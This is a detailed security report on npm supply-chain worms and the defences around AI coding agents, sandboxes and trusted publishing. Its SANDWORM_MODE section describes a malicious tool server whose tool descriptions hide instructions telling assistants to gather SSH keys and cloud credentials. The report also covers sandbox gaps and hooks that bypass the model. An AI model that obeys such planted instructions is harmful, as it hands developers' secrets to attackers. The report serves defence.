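An agent can also install malware on a machine, as the Nx advisory warned. When an agent runs npm's install command, any install script that npm allows runs with the same access as the agent's other commands, including access to any keys the developer has given the agent for its work. An approval prompt doesn't help much, because the user sees a routine request to install packages, not what a script in one of several hundred packages will do.

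Many users no longer see that request. By September 2026, Claude Code started by default in "auto mode" for subscribers to its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, a second model, called the classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Enterprise customers and people who pay through an API key still start in Manual mode, with the usual approval prompts.

The classifier's default rules allow the agent to install dependencies that the project already lists, which is sensible for everyday work because almost every JavaScript project needs it. But an agent under these rules on 26 August 2025 could have installed a malicious Nx release in a project without a lock file.

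Other default rules forbid things that Shai-Hulud did. For example, the classifier blocks the agent from requesting credentials from a cloud machine's metadata service and from pushing secrets to a public repository. These rules apply only to actions that the agent proposes. A worm in an install script runs its own code, so the classifier checks the install command but not what the worm does.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that auto mode is less risky than skipping permissions but still carries risk, and recommends using it in an isolated environment. npm 12 blocks install scripts, which removes much of the danger, but malware in a package's ordinary code can still run. Agents often install a package and then run the tests, which can start that code within seconds.

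### What an operating-system sandbox changes

A sandbox limits what a program can do while it runs. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that Claude Code makes permission decisions before a command runs, based largely on its text, while the operating system enforces the sandbox on the running process. A sandbox is the right kind of protection against a malicious package because an install command can do far more than its text suggests.

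Claude Code has a built-in sandbox for shell commands, and it also covers any scripts and programs that those commands start. Suppose an agent had installed a malicious Nx package inside it, with the defaults of 2026:

- **Reading files:** The script could have read most of the disk. In June 2026, Anthropic noted that the defaults still allowed access to SSH keys and AWS credentials.
- **Writing files:** The script could have written to the project folder and a temporary folder, but not to .bashrc or .zshrc, so it could not have added the shutdown line.
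- **Using the network:** Claude Code would have asked for approval the first time a command contacted a new site. The upload would have failed if the user had refused access to GitHub's API, but many developers would already have allowed it for their normal work.

The sandbox filters network traffic by domain name and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so it has the same weakness as the allowlists described earlier. Protecting the credentials is more promising. Users can list credential files and environment variables in a separate setting, and the sandbox then blocks commands from reading those files and removes the variables before each command runs. If the list had covered every place where the script could find a GitHub token, the script could not have created the repository for the stolen data.

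Anthropic documents several gaps in the sandbox. It is off by default and doesn't work on Windows without the Linux subsystem. If it can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside, and in bypass mode it does so without a prompt. Stricter settings close the last two gaps, but they are also off by default.

The sandbox also covers only shell commands. Claude Code's own file tools follow the permission rules, and other programs it automatically starts have the user's full access. Anthropic therefore tells users of bypass mode to run the whole agent inside a container, a virtual machine or its separate sandbox program, which is a research preview. Gemini CLI lets administrators require all of the agent's tools to run in a Docker container.

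None of this would have stopped the Nx malware from stealing tokens when a developer ran the installation or opened an editor with Nx Console, because the malware then started outside the agent's sandbox and could read the developer's files directly. A sandbox around the agent contains only what the agent starts, so developers also need the isolated installation described earlier for packages they install themselves.

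### Giving the agent its own credentials

A sandbox protects more when it holds little worth stealing. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, the agent works in a virtual machine run by Anthropic. The user's GitHub token stays outside that machine, and a proxy gives the session a limited credential for the repository access it needs. A malicious package could still misuse this credential during the session, but it could not take the user's full token.

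A limited credential of this kind would also have hindered the intruders in Google Cloud's case study, though they could still have reached the company's cloud account if the credential covered a repository that ran a workflow with access to that account.

On a laptop, a developer can get part of the same benefit by giving the agent no publish token and a separate GitHub account limited to one project. This works only if the agent can't read the developer's own credentials. A second token in the same home directory adds little protection, because malware can take both.

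Separate credentials also don't keep the project's code private. Anthropic warns that an agent in any sandbox with network access can leak whatever data it can read, and that an agent in a sandbox with write access to the project can still change its code.

### Forbidding bypass mode

Companies can stop whoever starts an agent from choosing its permission mode. In Claude Code, they do this through managed settings, which override user, project and command-line settings. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* gives an example that turns off bypass mode, blocks the agent from reading certain secret files, and ignores permission rules set anywhere else.

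Whether malware can change the policy depends on where it is stored. On macOS and Linux, it can be stored in a system directory, which a program normally needs administrator rights to change. Windows has a similarly protected location, but also one that the user, and therefore malware, could edit. Claude Code uses the editable location only if it finds no other policy. It can also fetch a policy from Anthropic's servers, but not for sessions that use another provider's service, so some companies need a copy on each machine.

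Gemini CLI has a similar system-wide file, in which administrators can disable YOLO mode. However, Google's *Gemini CLI for the enterprise* says a user can set an environment variable to make the program read a different file. Google suggests installing a small script that sets the variable correctly and starts the real program. This may stop a careless user, but malware could start the real program directly. In a 2025 copy of the guide, Google cautioned that these measures were not "a foolproof security boundary" and were meant to prevent accidental misuse.

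Google's *Enterprise Admin Controls* describes a stronger option for business customers, a strict mode that forbids YOLO mode. Strict mode is on by default, and users can't change it on their own machines.

| | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Normal starting mode | Auto mode on Pro, Max and Team plans; Manual for Enterprise plans and API keys | Asks for approval |
| How users turn on bypass mode | Command line or their own settings | Command line only |
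| How companies can forbid it | Managed settings | System settings file or admin controls |
| Sandbox | Built in for shell commands, off by default | Docker container, which administrators can require |
| Control over added tools | Company-managed list of tool servers | Allowlist of tool servers |

A ban on bypass mode would have blocked the exact commands the Nx malware used, but an attacker could still have used the agents. Claude Code's Manual mode lets the agent read files without asking for permission. The Nx malware also collected whatever the agents printed, so an agent that could not save its list of files might still have included some of them in its answer.

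The ban is more useful for stopping developers who are tired of approving commands from turning the prompts off. At least one more check then applies when an agent makes a mistake or follows hidden instructions. Companies that want to allow unattended work can limit bypass mode to containers that hold no important credentials.

### From starting agents to changing their settings

Later attackers found ways to use agents without starting them. In February 2026 Socket described SANDWORM_MODE, a worm in 19 npm packages, some with names resembling Claude Code and other popular tools. It stole credentials with ordinary code, as Shai-Hulud had done, but also added a malicious tool server to the settings of AI assistants.

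A tool server is a program that gives an agent extra abilities, such as searching a database. Agents connect to these servers through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The server describes its tools in text, which the model reads to decide when and how to use them. Whoever controls the server can therefore include instructions to the model in those descriptions.

The Hacker News and SC Media describe how SANDWORM_MODE used this:

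1. The first part of the malware stole credentials and cryptocurrency keys immediately.
2. The second part waited at least 48 hours on a developer's machine, and up to 96. On build machines it started at once, Help Net Security adds.
3. It then saved a tool server in a hidden folder, under a random name that looked like a developer's tool.
4. It added the server to the settings of Claude Code, Claude Desktop, Cursor, Windsurf and Continue, an assistant for VS Code.
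5. The server offered three harmless-looking tools with hidden instructions to read SSH keys, AWS credentials, .npmrc and .env files.

The Hacker News says the instructions then told the assistant to collect the files in a local folder for later theft, while Help Net Security says they told it to send them out. These could be two stages of the same process.

This method avoids some of the Nx attackers' problems because the developer starts the assistant, so it is probably logged in and has credit. But the developer also chooses the permission mode, which makes approval prompts more useful than they were against the Nx attack. In Claude Code's Manual mode, for example, the agent would normally need approval to copy the stolen files to a new folder. The model could also refuse.

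It's unclear how much the hidden instructions added. A local tool server is itself a program, and in Claude Code it runs with the user's full access, outside the built-in sandbox. The attackers could have programmed it to read the files directly, and the malware's other code was already stealing many of the same credentials. The instructions may have helped avoid detection, because an assistant reading files looks like normal work to security software. The server could also remain after the victim removed the package, and so reach credentials created later.

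Neither Help Net Security nor The Hacker News reports how often an assistant followed the instructions or how many people installed the packages. Cloudflare, GitHub and npm took down the attackers' servers, repositories and packages after Socket alerted them. CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (2026) presents the campaign as a new class of attack on AI-assisted development. The technique was new for this family of worms, but nobody can say whether the technique worked better than the Nx searches without results from victims' machines.

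The attackers also seem to have still been developing the malware. It included code to delete the user's files and a component that would have used a local AI model to rewrite the malware to avoid detection. Both were switched off in the packages The Hacker News describes.

### Settings that restart the malware

In the Mini Shai-Hulud wave of May 2026, the attackers got publishing rights through a project's own release process. They used agents more simply, by planting start-up commands in the settings of Claude Code and VS Code. Akamai notes that the commands in both tools remained after the victim uninstalled the infected package.

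In Claude Code, such a command is called a hook. Claude Code runs hooks directly, without involving the model, so the model cannot refuse. Hooks also run outside the built-in sandbox. Attackers who use hooks avoid most of the uncertainty that spoiled the Nx searches, but they can still make ordinary programming mistakes, as they did with the hook in Unit 42's sample.

The three attacks depended less and less on what the model did. The Nx malware needed it to carry out a search, and SANDWORM_MODE needed it to follow hidden instructions. Mini Shai-Hulud needed the coding tool only as a program that developers open often, and it used VS Code in much the same way.

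Claude Code guards the settings involved, but only against changes by the agent itself. Outside bypass mode, it doesn't automatically approve the agent's edits to its own settings, VS Code's project settings, .npmrc or the shell's start-up files. Depending on the mode, it asks the user, sends the edit to the classifier or refuses it. These checks don't apply to a worm that writes to those files with its own code.

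Even isolation can fail if the sandbox shares settings with the rest of the machine. Anthropic warns that a sandboxed session with write access to certain settings can leave behind hooks or tool servers that run without a sandbox the next time someone starts Claude Code. Anthropic's separate sandbox program blocks some of these changes by default, but on Linux it lists the files to block at launch and may miss files the session creates later. Anthropic tells users to deny access to the remaining settings and to review the writable folders after the agent has worked unattended.

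An allowlist of tool servers can help against attacks like SANDWORM_MODE. In Gemini CLI, administrators can list the approved servers by name and specify the program that each name should start. They need to do both. Without the list, a user or malware can add another server, and without the specified programs, a malicious server could use an approved name. The allowlist doesn't cover VS Code tasks or other programs' hooks, so victims have to check those settings after removing an infected package.

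## What do they show about registry tokens, and does removing tokens help?

Removing stored npm tokens helps most against worms, which spread by using the tokens they find on victims' machines. It helps less against attackers who can run code in a project's own release workflow. In 2026 attackers did this at several projects, and npm accepted their malicious packages as genuine releases.

### Why thieves wanted npm tokens

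Until late 2025, a stolen publish token could stay useful for years. npm's older "classic" tokens had no expiry date and covered every package their owner could publish. Owners could limit newer "granular" tokens to chosen packages, but npm set no maximum lifetime for them. Many tokens also worked without a second factor, and developers kept them in .npmrc files or build system secrets, where malware could easily read them.

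These weaknesses also saved people work. A team with 50 packages doesn't want to manage 50 tokens, and replacing a token every week is a nuisance.

The table compares what attackers released with a single token at Nx and at Postman, where the November worm infected a build machine. It also includes the 2026 attack on TanStack, a family of open-source libraries for building websites, in which the attackers had no stored token.

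| Attack | Credential | Packages | Malicious versions | First to last release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nx, August 2025 | One stored token | 8 | 19 | About 2 hours |
| Postman, November 2025 | One stored token | 17 | 51 | Within 15 minutes |
| TanStack, May 2026 | No stored token | 42 | 84 | Under 6 minutes |

The Nx token reached the fewest packages, but it still exposed a great many machines because Nx was so popular. The attackers got only one round of victims from that token, whereas the worms could use each additional token they stole on up to 20 packages in September and up to 100 in November.

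### How npm changed its tokens

In September 2025 GitHub announced that npm would soon allow only three ways to publish:

- from a developer's own computer, with a second factor;
- with a granular token that lasts seven days;
- through trusted publishing.

GitHub had planned to let the use of trusted publishing grow gradually, but it changed that plan because of the first Shai-Hulud worm. PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, had offered the feature since April 2023, more than two years before npm did.

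*Package Maintainers Call for Improvements to GitHub's New npm Security Plan* (Gooding, 2025) reports that maintainers supported the plan but worried about automated publishing, support for companies and the work of managing tokens. GitHub changed some details within days, and the rules it then introduced were looser than the plan. From mid-October, new tokens with publishing rights expired after seven days by default, but owners could choose up to 90. Automated jobs could still use tokens that skip the second factor.

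npm also cancelled classic tokens later than planned. GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) gave the date as mid-November, and GitHub's *npm security update* (2025) then set it at 19 November, but npm didn't cancel them until 9 December. Shai-Hulud 2.0 struck on 24 November, so classic tokens would have been useless to it if GitHub had kept to the earlier dates. How much this would have helped is unknown, because nobody has published how many of the worm's tokens were classic.

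The December change also removed a reason to keep a token on a laptop. According to GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025), a developer who logs in to npm now gets a two-hour session, and publishing still requires a second factor. Malware that copies the session can't publish with it alone.

The table lists the main changes to publishing. The dates come from GitHub, except the July 2026 date for the start of scanning, which comes from the security company Corgea.

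| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 31 July 2025 | Trusted publishing becomes generally available |
| Mid-October 2025 | New publish tokens last 7 days by default and 90 days at most |
| 5 November 2025 | GitHub announces the end of new classic tokens |
| 9 December 2025 | npm cancels all classic tokens and introduces two-hour sessions |
| April 2026 | Trusted publishing works with CircleCI, another build service |
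| May 2026 | Staged publishing: a maintainer can approve each release before npm makes it available |
| June 2026 | Important accounts become read-only for 72 hours after a new email address or the use of a recovery code |
| July 2026 | npm scans new versions for malware before anyone can install them |
| 18 September 2026 | Stage-only tokens, which can submit a version but not release it |
| 30 September 2026 | Trusted publishing can change version labels such as "latest" |
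| 2 October 2026 | Unused trusted publishing settings expire after 48 hours |
| January 2027 (target) | Tokens that skip the second factor can no longer publish directly |

Some later changes show why careful projects had kept tokens. Until April 2026, projects couldn't use trusted publishing on CircleCI. Until the end of September, even a project that published without tokens needed one to move a label after a release, as GitHub's *Opt-in dist-tag permissions for npm trusted publishing* (2026) explains.

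Stage-only tokens are for projects that can't move to trusted publishing yet. An automated job uses the token to submit a version, and a maintainer releases it with a second factor. But GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) warns that these tokens also allow other actions, including moving labels such as "latest". A thief couldn't use one to release malware, but could point "latest" at an old version with a known security flaw.

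### What a shorter lifetime would have prevented

A token's lifetime matters only if the thief waits before using it. Suppose that a theft is equally likely at any point in a token's life. If the token lasts L days and the thief waits d days, the chance that it still works is:

**1 − d/L** (or zero, if d is greater than L)

The table applies this to three delays from 2025, assuming that nobody cancels the token first.

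| Case | Delay before use | 7-day token still works | 90-day token still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postman's token, November | Under 10 minutes | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Nx's own token, August | About 2 days | 71% | 98% |
| Tokens from the Nx leak, if the September worm started with them | About 19 days | 0% | 79% |

A strict seven-day limit on token lifetimes would have made the npm tokens from the Nx leak useless by the time Shai-Hulud appeared. The 90-day maximum that npm chose would have left about four fifths of them working. Neither limit would have slowed the worm once it was running, because it used each token within minutes.

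Cancelling leaked tokens quickly can serve the same purpose as giving them a short lifetime. Since April 2025, people who find leaked GitHub personal access tokens have been able to submit them to GitHub for cancellation, and in March 2026 GitHub extended this service to OAuth tokens. OAuth tokens were the most common kind of secret GitGuardian found in the Nx leak, so the service would have been much more useful in August 2025 if it had already covered them.

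### TanStack: publishing rights without a stored token

On 11 May 2026 attackers published malicious versions of TanStack packages without stealing an npm token. TanStack used trusted publishing. Linsley (2026), in *Postmortem: TanStack npm supply-chain compromise*, the project's own account, describes the attack:

1. The attackers opened a pull request from a fork. A workflow that measured the size of TanStack's libraries ran the code in it. This workflow used pull_request_target, the same trigger as Nx's title check.
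2. The code could not publish anything, but it could write to the project's cache, where GitHub keeps downloaded files so that later jobs run faster. It put malicious files where the release workflow would look for them.
3. The attackers changed the pull request so that it appeared empty, then closed it.
4. Almost eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated change. This started the release workflow, which loaded the malicious files from the cache.
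5. The malware took the workflow's identity proof from the runner's memory and exchanged it for the right to publish on npm.

The person who wrote the size-measuring workflow saw part of the danger and meant to give the job read-only permissions. But GitHub saved the cache with a different credential, which those permissions didn't affect. This mistake was harder to spot than the one at Nx, where a workflow ran any code a stranger typed in a title.

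npm applied its rules correctly. It checked that the request came from TanStack's repository and release workflow, which it did. npm couldn't tell which program inside the job had made the request. In fact the workflow's own publishing step never ran, because the malware had broken the tests, and the malware contacted npm directly. Linsley considers the broken tests a piece of luck, because they made the attack easier to notice.

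One release workflow covered many packages, so the attackers could publish all 42 at once. InfoQ reports that developers on Reddit called trusted publishing a double-edged sword for this reason. Trusted publishing removes the long-lived token, but a compromised workflow can still get publishing rights for every package connected to the repository.

An outside researcher reported the packages publicly. Linsley says this took about 20 minutes, but in the same account's timeline the report came at about 19:50 UTC, half an hour after the first release. Like Postman in November, TanStack could not delete packages that others depended on, so it had to ask npm's staff to remove most of the versions.

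By then the malware was spreading to other projects. In *Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, Silva counted 373 malicious versions across 169 packages, and Akamai lists packages linked to Mistral AI, UiPath and OpenSearch among those affected. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, says the attack reached it the same day. Mandiant investigated and found no evidence that the intruders had tampered with the code Grafana delivers to users.

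In June 2026, GitHub restricted the ability of less trusted workflows to change the shared cache. Its standard download step also now refuses code from forks in the commonly abused triggers unless a project explicitly allows it. Together, these changes close the route into TanStack by default, but they don't change what npm accepts from a compromised release workflow.

### What provenance does and does not prove

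When npm introduced trusted publishing, GitHub (2025) said that every package published this way includes "cryptographic proof of its source and build environment". That is narrowly true, but the proof doesn't show that the package contains only code from the repository, that anyone reviewed that code, or that the runner was free of malware.

TanStack's case had none of the three assurances. Akamai reports that the malicious packages passed provenance validation, so anyone who checked where they came from would have found TanStack's real release process. According to the GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), the attackers hadn't modified the publish workflow, so reading it would not have revealed the attack either.

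Attackers got a similar result at Red Hat on 1 June 2026 by a simpler method. Unit 42 reports that the attackers used an employee's compromised GitHub account to add commits outside the normal branches of several repositories, which avoided code review. They then started workflows that published at least 32 malicious packages with valid provenance. An investigator could probably have used the provenance to find the unusual commits, but it gave ordinary users no warning.

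Missing provenance can be more informative, as it was for the Nx team. A package manager could refuse a version without provenance if earlier versions had it. This would have blocked the malicious Nx releases and would block many copies that a worm publishes with a stolen token, but it would not have blocked the TanStack packages.

### ChainDrop: the old tokens still worked

The day after the TanStack attack, the worm's source code appeared on GitHub. ITPro reports that TeamPCP, the group behind the worm, published it, and that copies probably survived after the original disappeared. Akamai can't confirm that the code is identical to the malware used against TanStack, but calls it fully functional. The published code encrypts stolen data so that only the holder of a specific key can read it. In a note in the code, the developers urge future users to put in their own key, which suggests that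 they expected other people to use the worm.

ChainDrop, the largest wave of summer 2026, began on 4 August. Aikido told ITPro that the attackers first compromised the GitHub account of a maintainer of keyv, a small library for storing data. *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (Underhill, 2026) also reports that the attack began with a compromised account. *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026), a Russian news report, adds that the attackers released the first malicious version of keyv through trusted publishing.

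After that, the worm spread in the old way, with stolen npm tokens.

npm had cancelled all classic tokens eight months earlier, so the worm must have used newer ones. The likeliest candidates are granular tokens for automated jobs, which can last up to 90 days and skip the second factor. npm plans to stop these tokens from publishing directly in January 2027. If it does, a worm that steals one will be able to submit infected versions, but a person will have to approve them before anyone can install them.

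Aikido counted 444 infected packages and 1,381 malicious versions. TechRadar's figure of over 1,300 packages, which Trent took for a later count, therefore probably refers to versions. The Russian report also gives 444 packages but 2,212 malicious releases, and nobody has explained the difference. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, says the packages are normally installed over two billion times a month.

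ChainDrop also encrypted the stolen data before uploading it to public GitHub repositories. Encryption stops other thieves from reading the data, but it also prevents researchers from finding and warning victims the way Wiz and GitGuardian did after the Nx attack.

### Scanning packages before release

Since July 2026, npm has held each new version for 5 to 15 minutes while an automated system checks it for malware. This could be a strong defence because it works even if attackers have valid publishing rights, and it doesn't depend on what users install or when.

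In September, Aikido found four packages that had passed the check despite containing the worm from the @antv wave in May. ITPro reports that the file was identical. Researchers had published its hash, a short fingerprint that any scanner can compare with a list of known malware. Eriksen of Aikido accepts that a scanner will miss some things, but argues that it should not miss a well-documented worm.

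GitHub says in a general post on supply chain security that developers publish over 30,000 npm packages a day, and that hundreds of those contain malicious code. It has a person confirm each package the scanner flags before npm acts, because a false alarm rate of even 1% would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases daily. The risk of false alarms justifies caution with suspicious-looking code, but not letting through an exact copy of a known worm, because two different files almost never have the same hash.

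It isn't known whether the scanner failed to recognise the file or flagged it and then released the packages before anyone had reviewed them. The second problem would be easy to fix by holding flagged packages until someone has reviewed them.

The Tensorlake package of 8 October seems to have passed the scan too, assuming npm checked it as usual. Researchers noticed it about 11 minutes after its release. The package normally has about 12,000 downloads a week, according to Mishcon de Reya, or about 13 every 11 minutes. Outside researchers can therefore keep the damage small even when npm's scanner fails, at least for packages of this size. keyv, which has 154 million downloads a week according to the Russian report, would have had about 168,000 in 11 minutes.

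### The risk that moved to GitHub

With trusted publishing, npm relies on GitHub to confirm who is publishing, so GitHub accounts, workflows and even repository names matter more than before.

In June 2026, Bloom Security reported to GitHub a flaw in how npm identified trusted repositories. npm relied on the names of the repository and its owner, and didn't check the permanent number that GitHub gives each repository and includes in the identity proof. If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, someone else could sometimes register the old name, add a workflow file with the right filename and publish the package. Bloom carried out the whole attack on its own test package. The package it published had valid provenance, which named the attacker's repository.

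Help Net Security reports that the flaw exposed more than 1,500 packages, which together had over a million downloads a month. That averages several hundred each, so most were little used. Bloom doesn't know whether anyone exploited the flaw.

GitHub's October fix makes a new trusted publishing setting expire unless the project publishes with it within 48 hours. *npm Puts a 48-Hour Clock on Unused Trusted Publishing Configurations* (Smith, 2026) describes the change as small but useful. The first successful release ties the setting to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub did not specify in its statement whether it applied this protection to settings that projects had already used. Maintainers with older settings should check that each one still names a repository they control.

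Stolen GitHub credentials are the larger problem. Three campaigns in autumn 2026 used them to attack repositories directly:

| Campaign | Start or discovery | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| GhostAction, new version | 8 October | Two accounts added a malicious workflow to hundreds of repositories; researchers found the file in tens of thousands |
| testmetest | 19–25 October | 42 repositories belonging to 11 owners |
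| wfx-loot | 10 November | 4,837 compromised accounts; malware ran in more than 1,800 repositories |

The GhostAction workflow stole the secrets stored for each repository's automated jobs and searched the repository's entire history for more. Some of the repositories had been inactive for ten years. Infosecurity Magazine reports that, as of 9 October, Socket had seen no malicious packages resulting from the attack on PyPI or on crates.io, the registry for the Rust language.

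testmetest also used npm packages. IlSoftware.it's *GitHub, il malware si nasconde dove la ricerca non guarda* reports that JFrog raised the count from 18 package names to 25, although some of the versions were harmless decoys. The attackers put their code in the repositories in files of about 13 megabytes, which GitHub's code search did not cover.

wfx-loot is the largest of the three by number of accounts. Its operator first opened a harmless-looking pull request to test whether a stolen token could change a repository, and did this in 61,764 repositories. About one in six of these belonged to someone other than the account's owner. Where the test succeeded, the attacker could add code that stole the secrets available to the repository's workflows, then remove it within a minute and delete the logs. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) reports that Aikido, which discovered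 the campaign, thinks the attacker mainly wanted secrets from build systems and was not trying to infect packages.

The malicious code still reached published packages through two of the affected projects, one for PHP and one for Go, which automatically published new versions when their repositories changed. In the Go module, the code was in a file that Go doesn't run. At least 50 of the compromised users appear to publish packages on npm or other registries, so an attacker who did want to start a worm could have infected more packages with the same access.

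The attacker also changed settings in victims' cloud accounts. On Microsoft's Azure, they added a rule that accepts identity proofs from the compromised repository's workflows. Trusted publishing uses the same mechanism. Because the rule contains no secret, replacing every password and token still leaves the attacker a way in. Victims have to find the rule and delete it.

### Would trusted publishing have protected Nx?

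The table shows how attackers entered each project and what allowed them to publish the first malicious version.

| Attack | Way in | Publishing rights for the first malicious version |
|---|---|---|
| Nx, August 2025 | Workflow flaw | Stored npm token |
| PostHog, November 2025 | Workflow flaw | Stored npm token |
| TanStack, May 2026 | Workflow flaw | Trusted publishing |
| Red Hat, June 2026 | Employee's GitHub account | Trusted publishing |
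| keyv (ChainDrop), August 2026 | Maintainer's GitHub account | Trusted publishing |

In all five cases the attackers got in through GitHub and used whatever publishing method they found there. Trusted publishing alone would probably not have prevented the Nx attack. In August 2025 the attackers could start the publish workflow on a branch containing their own script. The repository and workflow file would have matched those registered with npm, so the script could have obtained publishing rights directly instead of copying a token.

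The attackers would have had to publish while the job was running, on 24 August, instead of saving the token for two days and then releasing new versions throughout an evening. But their packages could also have had genuine provenance, and the Nx team would then have lost the clue that the packages were fake.

Nx has moved to trusted publishing and now also requires a person to approve every npm release with a second factor, according to Strumpflohner. Previously, access to the repository was enough to publish, and the team blamed that weakness for the size of the attack. npm's staged publishing has offered other projects a similar check since May 2026, but they have to turn it on.

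Approval works best when the malicious release is unexpected. If TanStack had required it, 84 versions would have been awaiting approval after two failed workflow runs, and a maintainer would have had good reason to reject them. An attacker who hides malware in a planned release is more likely to succeed, because the maintainer sees the expected version number and may not inspect the files. Even so, a worm spreads more slowly if a person has to approve each package's release.

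Combining trusted publishing with approval suits a project like Nx better than either measure alone. Trusted publishing leaves no npm token for malware to find on a laptop or in a build system, and approval limits what someone can do with a stolen GitHub account. But the approval covers only npm. In May 2026, attackers released a malicious version of Nx Console through the marketplaces for editor extensions, where npm's rules don't apply.
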